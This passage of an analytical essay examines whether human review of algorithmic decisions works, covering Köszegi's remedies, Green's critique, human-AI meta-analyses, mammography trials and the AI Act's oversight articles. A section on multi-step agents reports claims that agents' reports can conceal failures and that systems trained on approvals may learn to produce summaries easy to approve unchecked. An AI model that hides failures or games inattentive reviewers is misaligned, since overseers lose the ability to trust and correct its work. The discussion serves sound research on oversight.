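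Cutts replies that if a tool predicts better than people do and spreads its errors at least as fairly, people should resist the urge to correct it. If it predicts worse, nobody should use it until somebody has fixed it, because a judge with one defendant in front of her cannot repair a statistical flaw. The same is true of a doctor using the MELD score, which ranks patients for liver transplants. Women have a 19 per cent higher risk of dying on the waiting list than men with the same score, and no doctor can see that by looking at one patient.

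She therefore wants gatekeeping, which means using a tool only once someone has shown that it takes the right considerations into account in the right way. For a prediction about something like a medical outcome, a statistical test of accuracy and of the distribution of errors is enough. A prediction about what a person will do must also rest only on that person's own past actions, and the person must have had a fair chance to learn that those actions could have such consequences. COMPAS fails because it considers factors such as whether a defendant's parents separated, so Cutts would give its score no weight. A benefits office that rated claimants' fraud risk by their relatives' records would also fail, however conscientious its caseworkers.

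Köszegi assigns the gatekeeping to management, which should take overall accountability for the system. This remedy answers her argument more directly than her others do, because it places responsibility on people who have control. A weakness is that managers often buy these systems to save money, so they have a motive to approve them. Köszegi does not say who should check the managers' decisions.

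### Questions instead of proposals

Taken strictly, Cutts's dilemma leaves the person in the loop little to do. Köszegi's remaining remedies all concern that person, and they make sense only if people sometimes have information about a case that the tool lacks.

Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2023) describe such a case in *Reflection Machines*. A 40-year-old man had had back pain for over a year. A decision-support tool compared his questionnaire with the records of earlier patients and estimated his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28 per cent, and the surgeon sent him to a programme of physical and psychological treatment. The pain persisted, and a physiotherapist in the programme wondered whether he had spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. A scan confirmed it. Three months after an operation, the man had no symptoms. Clues to the stenosis, such as leg pain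 that began with walking and stopped with rest, had been present when he was referred.

A reflection machine would do what the physiotherapist did. It is a second program that runs beside the first and generates questions for the doctor instead of proposing a treatment. It looks for the weakest evidence in favour of the planned decision, the strongest evidence for the alternative, and missing tests that could have changed the recommendation. In this case, one question might have been what explained the leg pain. The questions deliberately add effort in order to interrupt a doctor who is about to agree out of habit.

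Köszegi says that experimental studies in medicine already show positive experiences with reflection machines, but the paper she cites, by Haselager and colleagues, doesn't support that. They call their back-pain machine "currently hypothetical" and list its effect on oversight among the questions that researchers still have to investigate, although an earlier project had built a technical proof of concept. The idea was still at an early stage two years later, when Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, sorted the kinds of question such a machine could ask and discussed them with five researchers.

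Results for related designs are mixed. Danry and colleagues (2023) found that explanations phrased as questions improved people's judgement. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) gave physicians evidence for and against a decision, and the physicians liked the chance to reflect but were no more accurate. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that users least liked the measures that best reduced overreliance, so an office that chooses a design by staff satisfaction may well pick a less effective one.

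### Advice after a first judgement

A simpler remedy is to have the caseworker read the file and form a view before the program shows its proposal. The proposal then cannot anchor her reading, and she has her own reasons to weigh against it.

Köszegi relies here on Langer and colleagues (2021), who gave 122 people five rounds of a personnel selection task in a laboratory. One group saw an automated ranking of the applicants before reading about them, another saw it afterwards, and a third never saw one. People who got the ranking afterwards were more satisfied with their decisions, and their self-efficacy rose more steeply than in the other groups.

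The roles of the waste sorters suggest that self-efficacy matters here, but satisfied, confident people can still be wrong, and neither result shows that they caught more of the system's errors. The remedy also takes time, because the caseworker has to read every file in full, and the office may have bought the program to avoid that.

### Explanations and training

Köszegi argues that people are more willing to take responsibility for a decision if they understand how the system reached its recommendation. She and Guglielmo Papagni argue that an explanation's exactness matters less than whether users understand it and find it plausible. Both emerge from a kind of negotiation between user and system.

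This may well make people feel accountable, but it is a risky safeguard against errors because a wrong recommendation can come with a plausible explanation, as it did in Shaw and Nave's experiments. A report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, includes the belief that transparency and explainable AI improve human oversight in its list of questionable assumptions. An explanation helps with oversight if it gives the caseworker something to check, such as the income figure the program used.

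Training should make her more likely to check. Köszegi wants workers to learn basic statistical ideas such as error and uncertainty and, citing Bahner and colleagues (2008), to experience system failures during training. Someone who has seen the program misread a payslip has a reason to open the next one. But she may then swing to algorithm aversion, so training would also have to teach how often the program fails and on which claims. An office can teach this only if it has measured it, so training also depends on management.

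### Workers in the design process

Lastly, Köszegi wants organisations to involve workers while a system is still being developed, instead of handing them a finished product and holding them responsible for its decisions. Workers know things the designers may miss. The Dutch consultation includes an example similar to the benefits office. A civil servant who might once have assessed a family's finances by talking with them at home now relies on an online form, and some situations are too complex for a form. The Dutch authority advises giving the assessor some flexibility in such cases. An official who had made those home visits could have told the designers which questions the form left out.

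Participation is also the remedy that could change the first premise of Köszegi's argument, because workers who help decide what the system does keep some of the control that delegation takes away. Her evidence for participation is indirect. She cites research by Dietvorst and colleagues (2016) and others showing that people need to feel in control before they will rely on an algorithm, and her own work with Zafari found that people who experience control are comfortable working with autonomous systems. These findings concern acceptance, and she cites no study that compares the errors people catch in systems they helped design with the errors they catch in systems that management installed without their input.

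## Whether human review can work: other positions and the evidence

Köszegi doubts that a person in the loop provides much oversight, yet most of her remedies are meant to help that person oversee better. Other researchers start from much the same evidence and reach different conclusions about what to do with the reviewer.

### What an overseer needs

For Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They name four things a person needs in order to do that:

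- causal power, meaning that she can change the outcome, which she can't if her supervisor reverses every override;
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough to notice a risk and to see which action would avert it;
- self-control, meaning that she can choose an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull job may prevent;
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk, which a caseworker with a bonus for closed files may not.

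On their account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Köszegi's complaint then becomes a test of whether oversight is effective. If it would be unfair to blame a caseworker for a wrong refusal because she had no time to read the file, the office had no effective oversight.

Köszegi and Sterz et al. both reject responsibility without control, but they differ on how easily an organisation can restore that control. Köszegi describes how a person can drift into being a go-between even while the override button works perfectly. Sterz et al. break such a drift down into causes an organisation can work on, and discuss sixteen factors in the technology, the person and the workplace. In one promising design, the system proposes a set of answers with a guaranteed probability of containing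 the right one. If the set holds a single answer, the system decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, this made the joint decisions more accurate.

Some of the sixteen factors are hard to fix. A caseworker who has to justify her decisions may read more carefully, but if only overrides require a report, she may accept a wrong proposal to avoid writing one. Reliability is even harder to address, because the more reliable a system is, the more reasonable it is for staff to attend to something else, and no office will buy a less reliable program to keep them alert. This is probably the best reply Köszegi could make.

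Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each condition is enough. In summer 2025, researchers from law, psychology, philosophy and computer science discussed the four conditions at a seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. In the organisers' report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues add that an organisation can make oversight effective only by measuring and revising it, for instance by counting how many wrong outputs its overseers detect and override. One working group, on software that matches applicants to jobs, separated reviewing individual matches from monitoring the algorithm as a whole, because long-term discrimination shows up only across many cases. Measurement could also show that the four conditions are not sufficient, if an office met them all and its staff still missed most errors.

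### Making the institution justify the system

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that any of these approaches requires, and he proposes a different safeguard.

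Green's evidence shows people both trusting algorithms too much and overriding them badly. Police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from the scores of risk-assessment tools, but typically to detain people whom the tool would release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Köszegi's go-between fits the police officers much better than the judges. Green also reports that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The evidence therefore better supports the view that human review is unreliable than the view that it cannot work.

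Green's other objection is that oversight helps an agency avoid responsibility for its algorithm. The Austrian Public Employment Service used an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers should get. It praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when the public objected, it called it only a "second opinion" for staff to review. An agency that argues this way can take credit for the algorithm's successes and blame its staff for the errors.

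Köszegi would agree with most of that. But Green adds that even excellent reviewers would not solve the problem, because some systems are unjust no matter how accurate they are, and a competent reviewer makes them harder to criticise. This objection applies to any proposal to improve the caseworker's reviewing without considering whether the office should have the program.

Green proposes two stages for high-stakes uses. In the first, an agency must show in writing that the algorithm crosses no red line, suits the decision and is trustworthy. If the agency relies on human oversight, it must also produce experiments showing that people can oversee this algorithm, preferably with lay people first and then with practitioners. In the second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the plan. One of his models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval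 before they use surveillance technology.

Green's scheme adds an outside check, which is missing from Köszegi's proposal that managers act as gatekeepers. He also criticizes the AI HLEG guidelines, which Köszegi signed, for setting no red lines and relying on human oversight instead. But a small municipality could hardly run the two rounds of experiments his scheme requires for each program, and a council can approve a bad system as easily as a manager can.

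### When corrections make things worse

Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested what happens when people are allowed to change a recommendation, and summarised the results in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs. In autumn 2021, 292 students at ETH Zurich used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or another person. The researchers matched the two sources so that their estimates were almost identical, and told the students that both were equally accurate on average.

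When the students had to accept the estimate unchanged, they chose the model 66 per cent of the time. Letting them adjust it raised that share by seven percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They were less likely to correct large errors than small ones, and tended to make smaller adjustments when they did correct large ones. Human correction of this kind is a weak safeguard against serious errors.

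Sele and Chugunova describe a trade-off between getting people to use a system and keeping its decisions accurate. They expect this trade-off to depend on the system's reliability and the reviewer's expertise and information. One could draw a stricter conclusion than theirs, that organisations should limit discretion, for example by allowing overrides only for listed reasons. Cutts's advice to leave the better predictor uncorrected is closer to this view.

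The result complicates Köszegi's recommendation to give workers a sense of control, which she bases partly on evidence that control makes people willing to use a system. Control did make the students willing to use the system, but accuracy still fell. However, the students had only a short profile, while a caseworker can call the applicant and ask why her income dropped in March. The case for limiting discretion is strongest where reviewers have no information that the program lacks.

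### Whether people and systems beat the better of the two

Much of this disagreement depends on an empirical question, whether people and programs decide better together than separately. Suppose an office compares caseworkers alone, the program alone, and caseworkers using the program. Researchers call the result augmentation if the combination does better than the caseworkers alone, and synergy if it also does better than the program alone. The EDPS lists the belief that combinations generally work better as a flawed assumption about oversight.

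Köszegi relies here on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. It measures effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. On average, humans and AI together did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.23).

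Köszegi's lecture slides, *Der Mensch als Cyborg?* ("The Human as Cyborg?"), report the direction of the paper's results correctly but get some details wrong. She counts 340 effects instead of the paper's 370. She says that combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone in 58 per cent of cases and better in 42 per cent. The paper's figures are 55.6 and 44.4 per cent, for decision tasks scored by accuracy. She also reports significant gains when people use AI to create content. That is true compared with people alone, but the gain over the better of the two was small (g = 0.19) and not statistically significant.

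Köszegi makes another, more important slip in saying that combinations of people and AI can succeed at decisions when people assess their own competence well and have high trust in it. Vaccaro and colleagues measured competence itself. Where people were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). A caseworker who is confident but no better than the AI therefore doesn't give the office this advantage. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest as a hypothesis, without having shown it, that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

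The table shows the percentage of correct answers in four of the experiments behind these averages. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) ran the first two, which had the same design and equally accurate AIs. In the third, by Lee and colleagues (2021), therapists gave feedback to a system that then produced the assessment. In the fourth, by Hemmer and colleagues (2023), a model classified the images on which its predicted accuracy was higher than a person's and passed the rest to a person.

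| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Identifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |
| Assessing physiotherapy patients | 75 | 87 | 93 |
| Classifying images, with the work divided | 67 | 75 | 84 |

In the last two experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone, even though the AI alone outperformed the people alone. Neither experiment had a person simply check a finished proposal. These results are encouraging for anyone redesigning the caseworker's job, but few experiments have divided the work between people and AI in advance, and in one of these, on writing summaries, people did best without AI.

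Newer systems have not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to gather and code 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 effects allowed the second comparison. Dividing the work between person and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, unlike in the 2024 analysis. The researchers treat these associations as exploratory, and they checked only small samples of the agents' work themselves.

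A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women seems to contradict all this. Gommers and colleagues report the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (January 2026). Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5 per cent of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI support, but chance could explain that difference.

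The trial involved specialists, real patients and serious consequences, so it is much better evidence about working life than a session with hotel reviews. It shows augmentation, as the meta-analyses did, but because both groups had radiologists, it cannot show whether they improved on what the AI would have done alone. It also doesn't rule out deference, because radiologists using a system that is usually right can detect more cancers overall and still accept its mistakes. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong.

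A trial with a third group, in which the AI decides alone, would settle the question for a given task. A benefits office could run one on past claims, with an independent panel establishing the correct decisions. The trial should count serious errors separately because, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper, people may be worth keeping if they prevent rare disasters, even if average accuracy falls. If caseworkers using the AI were less accurate on average than the AI alone and also made more serious errors, the office could no longer defend case-by-case review on grounds of accuracy.

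### Reviewing systems that act in many steps

In most of these experiments, the reviewer sees one proposal at a time, whereas an AI agent carries out a task in many steps and chooses its own actions. In a benefits office, it might request missing payslips, look up the rent, calculate the entitlement and draft the letter. If it attributes a flatmate's income to the applicant in the second step, a resulting refusal will be wrong even if every later calculation is correct. A caseworker who reads only the letter is unlikely to notice the error.

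Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that with AI agents "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents keep asking for permission until users stop paying attention to what they approve. They produce more intermediate material than anyone can read, and their reports can conceal failures. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan. People also lose the skills they would need to step in.

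Much of this repeats Bainbridge's irony and the cognitive surrender that Köszegi describes in her 2026 lecture, but the feedback loop is new. If developers train a system on users' approvals, a tired user's approval counts as a success, and the system may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking. Besides the person adapting to the system, as Köszegi describes, the system also adapts to the person's inattention, so an office's oversight could get worse without any change in its procedures.

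The paper builds its argument on earlier research, some of it self-reports and preliminary findings, and does not measure how many errors people miss in long agent runs. Mitchell and colleagues also think developers and employers can do a good deal about the problem. Several of their proposals resemble Köszegi's, such as having people record their own view first and practise the task without AI. Others, such as presenting related actions as one batch or requiring explicit verification before a consequential step, suit agents in particular.

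They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. This avoids the ambiguity of Wagner's overruling rate, because missing a planted error is always a failure of the review. The method is a form of workplace surveillance, as they acknowledge, and a manager could easily misuse the results.

Researchers could also use planted errors to test whether review keeps up with more capable systems. They would place errors at different points in long tasks and follow the same reviewers for months, through several generations of agents. If reviewers kept catching errors at the same rate, the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set would look achievable. If the rate fell despite training, breaks and good interfaces, step-by-step approval could not serve as the main safeguard, and Green's question of whether to use the system at all would become more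 pressing. Even a good result would be incomplete, because researchers can plant only the errors they think of, and a system more capable than its reviewers may make others.

### What better systems change in Köszegi's case

In her writing from 2022 to 2024, Köszegi holds that AI cannot replace human judgement. In the slides, she contrasts human thinking, understanding, evaluating and feeling with machine calculating, simulating and hallucinating. She illustrates the contrast with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room (1980), in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols. She concludes that decisions need human prudence in Aristotle's sense, the ability to act appropriately in a particular case given everything relevant to it.

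Much of this is out of date as a claim about performance. AI did better than people alone in 249 of the 370 comparisons in the 2024 meta-analysis, and all of those experiments appeared before July 2023. By late 2026, AI systems were proving long-open mathematical conjectures and completing large software projects. An office can no longer assume that its caseworkers judge an ordinary claim better than an AI program does. Caseworkers keep an advantage where they can find out something relevant that the program doesn't have. Some decisions, such as some exceptions for hardship, have no agreed right answer, so an office can't choose between caseworker and program by comparing their accuracy.

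Searle's argument is about understanding, so better performance does not refute it, and the argument cannot show that a system's decisions will be worse than a person's.

The accountability part of Köszegi's argument does not depend on how well the system performs. An applicant can demand reasons from an official, an employer can discipline that official, and a court can order the agency to pay. A program does not become answerable in these ways by making fewer mistakes. Better systems strengthen Köszegi's point, since a caseworker has less to add to a very good program but her name is still on the letter. Yet the argument shows only that somebody with control must answer for the decision, not that a person must make each one. The person who answers could be the head of the agency.

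### Whom Article 14 should bind

The AI Act only loosely matches responsibility for automation bias to control over its causes. Article 14 obliges the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but the bias occurs among the deployer's staff. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, trace this mismatch to European product safety law, which concentrates on whoever supplies the product. They point out that psychological research finds causes on both sides. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls training, working conditions and workload, including how much time a caseworker has for each file.

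Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers must also enable overseers to be aware of the bias, as far as deployers control its causes. They call this reading plausible, but a court could disagree. The reading would fit Köszegi's emphasis on management.

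Enforcement would be hard under either reading. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrong decision seldom proves bias, since a careful caseworker can also be wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts, who might check the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention. They also warn that providers could protect themselves by designing systems that encourage people to reject too many recommendations. The deployer and the applicants would suffer from those mistakes. They suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that the required measures can change with the evidence.

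The question of whom the law should bind is partly about fairness, which no experiment can settle, but the factual part can be tested. Researchers could give several offices the same program with different interfaces, separately vary the training and the time per file, and count how many planted errors reviewers miss. If the interface accounted for most of the difference, Article 14 would be aimed at roughly the right party. If time and training did, lawmakers would have good reason to put the duty to counter automation bias in Article 26 and explicitly assign it to the deployer.
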